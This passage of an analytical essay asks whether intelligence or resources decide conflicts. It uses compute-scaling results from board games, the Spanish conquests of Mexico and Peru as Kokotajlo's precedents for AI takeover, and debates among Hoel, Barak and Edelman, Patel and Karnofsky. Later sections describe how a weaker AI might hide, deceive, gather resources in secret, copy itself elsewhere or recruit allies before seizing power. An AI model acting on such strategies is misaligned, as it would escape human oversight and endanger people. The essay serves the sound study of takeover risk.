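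In Oware and checkers, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not simply reached the limit of perfect play. Neumann and Gros at first blamed the way they had encoded the Oware board. In their 2024 follow-up, they instead suggest that the cause is how often different positions occur. In both games, pieces leave the board during play, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. In Oware, the largest networks learned these easy endings better but got worse at the openings, where good judgement matters more. The evidence for checkers is less clear.

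### What "similar intelligence" means here

Yudkowsky claims that the wealthier of two equally intelligent sides will usually win. This is awkward to test with compute because compute makes a player better at the game, whereas an extra rook gives a chess player an advantage without improving their skill. If "equally intelligent" means equally rated, the ratings already include the effect of each player's compute, so both players should score 50% against each other, whichever has more.

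The claim is more informative if intelligence means how efficiently a player uses its resources, which is close to Yudkowsky's own definition. Jia and colleagues give a version of the contest formula that separates efficiency from effort. With compute as the effort, it becomes

$$P_1=\frac{a_1C_1^{\alpha}}{a_1C_1^{\alpha}+a_2C_2^{\alpha}}$$

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how efficiently each side turns compute into a chance of winning. Two players of the same design have the same *a*, so they are equally intelligent in this sense, and the one with more compute is the favourite.

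The board-game results support Yudkowsky's claim as long as play is not close to perfect, but a player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of only 56% to 70%, depending on the game. To score 90%, a player needs about six times its opponent's compute in Hex and several hundred times in Oware.

The exponent also determines how much extra compute a player needs to make up for a worse design. Suppose *a*₁ is ten times *a*₂. With the Hex exponent, the less efficient player needs about 6 times as much compute as its opponent to play equally well. With the Connect Four exponent, it needs about 66 times as much.

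## Why small Spanish forces defeated the Aztec and Inca empires

When two programs share a design, the one with more computing power usually wins. Yudkowsky similarly claims that the wealthier of two equally intelligent sides will usually win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and in 1521 his side captured the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor prisoner with 168 men. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they fought, so their victories seem to count against Yudkowsky's claim.

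### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, concludes from these campaigns that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and its members are quarrelling. Its technology and strategy have to be better than its opponents', but not by much. Kokotajlo offers the campaigns as precedents for a takeover by AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he was answering people who thought a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined.

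His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. Kokotajlo is not a historian and calls this explanation a guess.

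However, the thought experiment removes more than experience. Five hundred local warriors would have belonged to one of the region's rival peoples and could not have claimed to speak for a powerful king overseas. Kokotajlo himself says this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience.

### The Mexican campaign

Estimates of the armies vary widely, but the change between 1519 and 1521 is much larger than the uncertainty.

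| Date | Event | Spaniards with Cortés | Indigenous allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 1519 | Landing in Mexico | 500–600 | about 200 | |
| 27 May 1520 | Battle against a rival Spanish force | 266 | 200 | 900 |
| 30 June 1520 | Flight from Tenochtitlan | 1,000–2,000 | 12,000 | at least 20,000 |
| 26 May 1521 | Start of the siege | about 1,000 | 50,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |

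Cortés's first allies were Cubans he brought with him. He also had 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, though Kokotajlo counts 13 horses. On the way inland he fought the Tlaxcalans, whose independent state lay entirely within Aztec territory, and then allied with them.

In November 1519 Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people and the capital of the Mexica, who dominated the Aztec Empire. In the traditional account, he soon took their ruler, Montezuma, hostage in his own palace and governed through him.

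Cortés had no permission for his campaign, and the governor of Cuba sent 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left some of his own men in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast and defeated Narváez's force. He then recruited the survivors, so most of the Spaniards he led back to the city had come to Mexico to arrest him.

The city rose against the Spaniards. Montezuma died, apparently murdered by them, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Mexica drove them out. Between 800 and 1,200 Spaniards and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans were killed or captured. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala and built a much larger coalition while smallpox spread through the region. The final siege, with 13 small warships on the lake around the city, lasted from May to 13 August 1521.

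### The Peruvian campaign

Pizarro reached the Inca empire just as a civil war was ending. Atahualpa had defeated his brother and was camped near Cajamarca with an army of about 40,000, so he felt he had little to fear from meeting the Spaniards, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro's 168 men ambushed Atahualpa's attendants and seized him. The army nearby did not attack, perhaps because it feared for his life. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom in gold but executed him anyway in 1533, and they took the capital, Cuzco, the same year with the help of local allies.

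The Spaniards ruled through Manco Inca until he escaped and raised an army. In 1536 he besieged Cuzco, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The defenders of Cuzco began with fewer than 1,000 Andean allies. That number rose above 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides. Without these allies, the Spaniards would probably have lost the city. Manco eventually withdrew to the mountains, where Inca resistance continued until 1572.

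### What was new to the defenders, and for how long

Seizing a ruler at a friendly meeting was a standard Spanish method. According to SuperSummary's guide to historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the Spaniards routinely held indigenous leaders for ransom, used them as puppets or killed them. Neither empire had dealt with these invaders before, but the Incas understood deception, as one reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out, and European kings also walked into ambushes. Atahualpa probably misjudged what 168 men would dare to do in front of his army.

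In the forum discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo compared these empires with Japan. By the time Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open, the Japanese government had been following foreign events for years through Dutch and Chinese visitors, and the Dutch had warned it about the expedition. Kokotajlo guessed that Japan's leader would have stayed well away from Perry, then checked and found that he had. He gives this little weight, since Japan was also more united and Perry perhaps less rapacious.

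Horses were also new, and small groups of cavalry scattered thousands of infantry in the early battles. One reader quoted a military historian who thinks that horses, steel, ships or disciplined formations would each have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. If so, the edge that Kokotajlo calls "modest" was large. Kokotajlo replies that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times and that many exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload. According to SuperSummary, Restall gives most of the credit to the steel sword because it was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexico.

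The Mexica and the Incas both adapted within a few years. The Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, as the historian Jason Dyck notes in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books on the conquests. On 30 June 1521 the Mexica beat back an assault on Tenochtitlan and captured a Spanish warship and at least 40 Spaniards, whom they later killed. Holding a ruler also stopped giving the Spaniards control over his people. The Mexica fought on under new leaders after Montezuma, and Manco, at first a puppet ruler, became the Spaniards' most dangerous opponent in Peru.

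The Go program KataGo kept losing to the same trick until its developers retrained it. People can learn to counter a surprise themselves, so an attacker has to gain from it quickly. By the time the Incas had learned to fight cavalry, the Spaniards held Cuzco and had Inca nobles on their side.

Neither empire could do much about an enemy from overseas. The Mexica destroyed most of an invading army in 1520, but they could not reach the ports that supplied the next one. They also had homes, families and harvests to protect, while the invaders risked only their own lives.

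### Disease and civil war

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, destroyed societies that had no immunity, and that the Spaniards defeated what was left. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion applied at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

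Kokotajlo's main objection is that disease alone can't explain victory against such large numbers. If an empire outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to 1 and an epidemic kills 90% of its people, the invaders still face odds of 1,000 to 1. Barnett answers that so many deaths would also destroy the chain of command. If the empire's fighting strength fell by 99.9%, the odds would be only 10 to 1, and steel and horses might make up the difference. Kokotajlo also thinks that closer to half the population had died by the time of the conquests, and that later epidemics raised the toll.

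The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox arrived in 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and entered the capital, so it can't explain either event. It killed people on both sides, including Maxixcatzin, one of the Tlaxcalan rulers who had agreed to the alliance. But it struck before the final siege, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as military resources and strategy in explaining the fall of the city. It also largely spared the Spaniards, which must have helped them dominate their allies afterwards.

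In Peru the epidemic came before the invasion. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in about 1526, and two of his other sons then fought over the throne. The epidemic therefore led to the civil war, and nobody can say how Pizarro would have fared without them. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common anyway, so a patient invader will often find one. That is reasonable, but it limits the lesson to empires that have already split, and Barnett thinks this version is close to trivial.

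Kokotajlo's other reply is that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. However, Afonso took ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home. The same military historian says that almost nothing else in the Indian Ocean could beat his warships. His success shows that small forces could make important conquests without an epidemic, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without one.

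### Who supplied the soldiers

Kokotajlo himself estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, which is the most serious problem for the claim that a few men defeated an empire. If 500 Spaniards had fought 80,000 Mexica warriors alone, each would have had to match 160 opponents. At the siege, Cortés's coalition had between 51,000 and 201,000 people against 80,000 to 300,000. Depending on which figures are right, it had between a sixth and two and a half times as many people as its opponents.

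Numbers therefore did matter in the decisive battle, but Cortés's side had gained nearly all of its strength since landing. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, and these can include defeated rivals. Recruiting an opponent's subjects is especially valuable because it also weakens the opponent. If towns with 30,000 warriors change sides, the gap between the armies closes by 60,000.

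One reader of the talk compared the conquests to an epidemic, suggesting that once an invader's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. Another thought the invaders found allies because the region's peoples were already looking for help against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala fits the second account better. It had resisted the Aztecs for generations, and it joined Cortés after fighting him, before he had won anything important against the Aztecs.

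Some historians doubt that Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans. In Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the Tlaxcalans choose the Spaniards' route to the capital and plan the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. The review describes the final siege as largely a war between factions of nobles among the Nahua, the wider people that included both the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans. On this account, the Spaniards were a thousand unusual soldiers whom Tlaxcala added to its own side. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets using the term "native allies" at all, because local leaders often started these alliances.

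The weakness of that account is that the Spaniards ended up ruling Tlaxcala. They broke their treaties and asserted authority over the peoples who had fought beside them, although Tlaxcala kept a privileged status. A huge coalition took the capital in two years, but Spanish control of the region came much more slowly, with resources that Cortés did not have in 1521. More Spaniards and more epidemics arrived over the following decades, and Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century.

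### How much to trust the victors

Most of the familiar story comes from people who had a stake in how it was told. Restall said in *Questioning the Conquest* (Publishers Weekly, 2017) that many of the "facts" he checked, including Montezuma's supposed surrender on 8 November 1519, were invented or spread 500 years ago. Cortés's letters to the king of Spain shaped nearly every later history, and he was acting illegally during the events they describe. The evidence for Peru is even thinner. Few people recorded the last days of Inca rule at the time, and Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts.

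This most weakens the claim that the Spaniards won through strategic cunning, because the best evidence for it is the conquerors' own description of their plans. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall rejects the idea that the Spaniards outwitted the Aztecs and attributes their victory to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. He considers Cortés a mediocrity whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly, and thinks the captains of the various Spanish factions made the important decisions in Mexico.

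Restall even doubts that Montezuma was ever a prisoner. He thinks Montezuma drew the Spaniards into the city to add them to his collections of people and animals, and housed them near his zoo. Cañizares-Esguerra accepts this as proven, but Montezuma left no account of his motives, so it is an inference. That motive wouldn't make the decision a good one either, and the historian Marshall Eakin, reviewing the same book in 2018, calls letting Cortés in a "monumental miscalculation". If Montezuma was never a hostage, the capture of a ruler explains the fall of the Incas but not of the Aztecs.

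One of the books that restored Kokotajlo's confidence in his essay was *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru*, apparently the histories that William Hickling Prescott wrote in the 1840s. Dyck calls Prescott the main source of the story that brave, resourceful Europeans overcame passive natives, so Prescott is a poor check on whether Spanish cunning was decisive. Dyck also thinks it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat massive empires, because the question leaves out most of the people who fought. That criticism only partly applies to Kokotajlo, who discusses the Spaniards' allies at length.

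### Three successes and the expeditions that failed

To the objection that he picked three lucky conquerors, Kokotajlo answers that three men from the same small region, within one generation, are unlikely to have succeeded by chance, and that there were few failures to leave out. He also predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar one elsewhere, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This does test the idea, but only mildly, because someone searching for great conquerors will not find the failed ones.

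When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If all of them count as attempts, Cortés and Pizarro make up 14% to 25% of the total. If only expeditions that reached a large empire count, the success rate is far higher, but there are very few cases.

Several failures involved the same weapons and even the same people:

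- Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. He lost many of his party, including indigenous people he had forced to come, in the snow of the Andes. Another Spaniard had reached the area first, and Alvarado returned to Guatemala.
- The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.
- In Yucatán, the Montejo family looked for a rivalry like the one between Tlaxcala and the Mexica. They had to settle for unreliable alliances with small Maya dynasties, and the Spaniards never controlled the whole peninsula.

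Alvarado was defeated by the mountains and a competitor rather than an Inca army, so we can learn little from his case about fighting a larger opponent. Yucatán is more informative because the Montejos had Spanish weapons and knew what had worked in Mexico, but found no emperor to capture and no single tribute system to take over. Large empires may have been easier to conquer than we would expect from their size, because they had a centre to seize and many resentful subjects to recruit.

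Three successes so close together probably share a cause, as Kokotajlo rightly argues, so they are weaker evidence for a general rule than three unrelated cases would be. Pizarro followed Cortés's example, both men had the same weapons, and both fought peoples who had no experience of cavalry and no inherited resistance to smallpox. The conquests do show that a side can defeat opponents who start with more power. To estimate how often a weaker side succeeds, someone would have to list every expedition against an organised state, including the failures, and record what allies it found and whether an epidemic had arrived first.

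## Whether generality or resources would decide contests in the open world

A conflict between states, companies or AI systems has no fixed list of legal moves. Nobody has a fair sample of such contests, so most writers argue from general principles and illustrate them with games. Some expect the side with broader abilities or greater intelligence to win, while others give more weight to resources, authority or specialised skill.

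### Moving the contest elsewhere

An agent with more kinds of action can look for one that its opponent can't counter. Kasparov, for example, had options besides chess, so he could have stopped Deep Blue by kicking it off the table. In the forum post *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur described playing Stockfish with pieces missing. One reader thought the result too obvious to need an experiment, writing that of course you can beat something much smarter than you if you have more options than it does.

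More options only help if the agent can use them before the contest is over. Let *s* be a general agent's chance of winning inside a specialist's domain, *g* its chance elsewhere, and *q* the chance that it moves the contest in time. Its overall chance of winning is

$$P=qg+(1-q)s$$

Suppose *s* is 1% and *g* is 95%. The general agent is the favourite only if it can move the contest at least 52% of the time. If it moves one contest in ten, it wins about 10% of contests. *g* may also be lower than it looks, because narrow systems usually have owners who can respond.

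### Whether you can name the opponent's mistake

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against relying on surprise. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, they mock a typical film plot in which a ten-year-old beats Magnus Carlsen with moves too illogical for any professional to consider.

They propose a test for when an opponent deserves more respect than that. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in a domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways she falls short of her goals. She is "epistemically efficient" if he can't predict any of the ways her beliefs are wrong. Neither requires perfection. Carlsen makes losing moves against Stockfish, but an ordinary player without a computer can't point them out.

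This test is useful because anyone who hopes to win by surprise must name the program's mistake in advance. But a program with a superhuman record can still fail it by making mistakes that people can predict. A beginner can predict that Stockfish will overrate its chances in a fortress, although this rarely helps the beginner win. Pelrine could predict how KataGo would misplay a ring of stones, and this did help him win.

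Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a general superintelligence, which might notice the first lost ring or read about the attack beforehand. That is plausible, but it requires learning from outside the game as well as playing well.

### How soon extra skill stops helping

A careful player can draw noughts and crosses against any opponent, so extra intelligence soon stops helping in that game. One reader of the amateur's post argued that it keeps helping for longer in chess, which has more positions and moves, and for much longer in the physical world. This reader thought humans deal with the world about as well as a four-year-old plays a third game of chess. Another reader concluded that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive in the physical world.

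However, the size of a game is a poor guide to how much skill it rewards. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of a million, and whoever takes the last match wins. The number of possible games is enormous, but the second player can always win by taking enough matches each time to bring the total for the two turns to four. Extra skill only helps if there are plans much better than the ones ordinary players already find.

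Readers disagreed about whether human society leaves room for such plans. One thought its institutions were badly designed and easy to bring down, citing Operation Bernhard, a German scheme in the Second World War to forge British banknotes. This reader suggested that the Germans could have destroyed trust in the currency with more forged money and more ruthlessness. Another replied that Britain could have used bank and tax records to undo the gains and then issued more secure notes. A society can change its rules when someone exploits them, which neither KataGo nor Timber Hill's program could do by itself.

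Some starting positions are also hopeless at any level of skill. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI that is a hundred times smarter than a person but has to play chess with only a king and pawns. He expects even a weak player to beat it. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks top human players would probably win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late, because thinking a hundred times faster doesn't speed up the AI's side of the game.

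Hoel concludes that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, the opposite of what the amateur's readers expected. He reports no StarCraft matches to support this. His chess example is probably right, but Leela's results at queen odds show how easy it is to misjudge how large a handicap makes a position hopeless.

### Why a weaker but smarter side might wait

In chess, a player who is a queen down still has to move every turn. Outside games, a smarter but weaker agent can often put off the fight. One of the amateur's readers said it might meanwhile cooperate, make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret. The reader found it implausible that such an agent would go to war at once, since even a human in its place could think of a better plan.

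The amateur said it's "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". That remark was about an AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. Such an AI doesn't choose when the fight starts.

Waiting helps an agent only if it gains strength faster than its opponent. Suppose the agent starts with a thousandth of its opponent's resources and doubles its own every month. If the opponent's resources stay the same, the agent catches up in ten months, but if the opponent finds it after six, it enters the fight with only about 6% of the opponent's resources. If the opponent's resources double every two months, catching up takes twenty months.

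Another reader pointed out that the real world doesn't have turns, so a much faster agent might act a thousand times for every action by its opponent. Speed would matter most on computer networks, where acting takes little longer than deciding, and least where the agent has to wait for a factory or an experiment.

### What foresight is worth in a chaotic world

In a chaotic system, small errors in what you know about the present grow until a forecast is useless. If errors double every τ days, a starting error ε reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after

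$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, knowing the present a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Hoel therefore asks how a superintelligent agent could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather.

One of his readers answered that an agent wouldn't need to predict the weather if its plan worked in any weather. A commenter on the amateur's post added that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. The Spaniards in Mexico benefited from the smallpox epidemic and the arrival of Narváez's army, though they had foreseen neither. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a long plan with many branches, but it is much less of a problem for an agent that keeps revising its plan.

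Unpredictability makes single contests more even. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent encounters. It has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 encounters, but only a 55% chance if one encounter settles everything.

### Humans with narrow tools

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use chaos to argue that people could compete with a very capable general planner. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, they accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields and may come to have long-term goals. But they point out that its opponents would be using AI too.

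They distinguish short-term work, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that take years and that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has tried them. They then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while the other is run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because extra intelligence helps less as the planning horizon gets longer. People can also check a good idea more easily than they can discover it, so the human executive can use an AI's suggestions without handing over control.

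As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The middle column gives standard deviations above average.

| Occupation | Test score above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayor | 0.6 | 679,000 |
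| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

These figures are weak evidence about AI because they show which men got the jobs, not how well a far more able man would do them. Among the chief executives, scores also rise with firm size, so ability may matter more when the decisions are bigger.

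Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess raises another difficulty. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Such tournaments later died out, presumably because the person no longer added anything. The human chief executive could become unnecessary in the same way, unless long-term strategy differs from chess as much as Barak and Edelman believe.

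Readers of their essay objected that an AI would need only one long-term plan that humans couldn't match, and that scientists and engineers depend on long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

The most useful part of the argument is its comparison of whole teams. A person with a chess engine and an AI with a chess engine are both general agents with a narrow tool. When both sides have good specialised tools, the outcome depends more on who can coordinate them and who has more.

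### Authority and numbers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that discussions of AI confuse the two. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he argues, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should be running the world. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. His example is Donald Trump, whom he considers powerful because hundreds of millions of people see his government as legitimate.

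Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence avoids the Stalin problem because it accounts for the resources an agent uses, and Stalin had those of a whole state. It is harder to answer Patel's other point, that training an AI to write software doesn't automatically give it authority over anyone.

But people can give it that authority. One of Hoel's readers thought humanity was more likely to hand its decisions to AI voluntarily than to lose a war against it. An AI can also cooperate with copies of itself. A commenter on Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals, each combining a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Such copies wouldn't need to win over the public first, though how well they would cooperate is an open question.

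Patel also expects groups to matter more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs only about as capable as people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Resources would decide that contest because both sides would be equally general.

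### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hoel also argues that being good at some things makes it harder to be good at others. He expects many specialised AIs, like species adapted to different niches, rather than a single mind that is best at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They reason that an agent dividing a fixed budget equally among *n* tasks has 1/*n* of it for each, a share that approaches zero as *n* grows. They doubt that one AI asked both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

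They also appeal to a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. Let *f* be a problem, *a* a search method, *m* the number of different options it may try, and *C* a score that depends only on the results it has seen. For any two methods,

$$\sum_f P(C\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(C\mid f,m,a_2)$$

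For example, suppose two boxes may each contain a coin, which gives four arrangements. Opening the left box first finds a coin immediately in two of the four, and so does opening the right box first. Neither method is better if all four are equally likely.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods tie across a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and rearranging the results among the options always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets meet the second requirement, and those that matter in practice probably don't. If coins are more common in left-hand boxes, for example, opening the left box first is the better method.

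Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data also tend to have simple patterns. They found that neural networks designed for one subject, such as images, could compress data from seemingly unrelated subjects. A single learning method can therefore do well across many real subjects.

A further limitation is that the theorem fails for self-play, in which a program trains a champion to face an opponent later. Wolpert and Macready proved this in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). The champion's score depends on the opponent's most damaging reply, which may never have come up in training.

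Suppose a player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the player scores either ½ or 1 in every outcome. In training, the player has seen one reply to each move. The first move scored ½, so its worst score must be ½. The second scored 1, and its untested reply is equally likely to give ½ or 1, so its worst score averages ¾. The player should choose the second move, and a rule that picks it does better than one that picks the first, even averaged over all possible games.

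Some ways of preparing for a contest are therefore better than others, even with no knowledge of which game is coming. This undermines the argument from the theorem that no method of preparation can be generally superior, but it doesn't prove that general agents beat specialists. Wolpert and Macready also found that the original theorem still holds for typical biological evolution, which produces no champion for a later match. This gives some support to Hoel's comparison with species, but only when averaged over all possible environments.

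Limited budgets are still a good reason to expect specialists to do well in their own domains, but we can't infer from them how large the advantage will be, as a commenter notes in *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*. With a larger budget, someone could combine all the specialists into one system. A general agent can sometimes use a specialist too, as the CheatBench agents tried to do when they asked a chess engine for moves.

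Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that human intelligence is specialised, saying that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited amounts of these. This reply is strong in a contest, because an opponent may win before the general agent has finished learning.

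### When the specialist wins first

A narrow agent doesn't need breadth to win if the contest is decided within its own domain. The smallpox virus doesn't plan, and it can do little except infect people and multiply, using methods that natural selection produced. Yet it killed an Inca emperor, who commanded an empire but had no effective response. Much later, people developed a vaccine and eradicated the disease. The virus was still as good at infecting unprotected people as before, but it could not adapt to vaccination in time.

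A guided missile is even narrower. One flying at 800 kilometres an hour reaches a target 400 kilometres away in half an hour. An AI running in the target building might think of an excellent plan that takes a week to carry out, but the plan would be useless unless the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that is good at only a few things. If it could break into the computers everyone else depended on, its opponents' other abilities might not help them in time.

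### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different contests. The amateur's rogue AI is caught early, so people choose the time and place of the fight, whereas an AI that waits and makes allies can choose the time and place itself. Both predictions can be right, and which one applies to a real case depends on which side can start, delay or move the contest. The Spaniards had this advantage over both the Aztecs and the Incas.

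The outcome also depends on how fast each side can put its resources to use. A country may need years to convert car factories into weapons factories, while an AI with spare computers can start more copies of itself almost immediately. Timber Hill's wealth didn't protect it while its program kept following the same rule.

The remaining question is whether an attacker can keep testing the narrow side for weaknesses. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of finding one, the chance of success within *n* attempts is

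$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The KataGo attackers could practise against a frozen copy of the program for as long as they liked. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero could also return to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible in the real world. Someone planning a coup may get only one attempt, and the government will be on its guard if that attempt fails. But if the target relies on a program that anyone can download, the attacker can practise in private and reveal the weakness only in the real attack.
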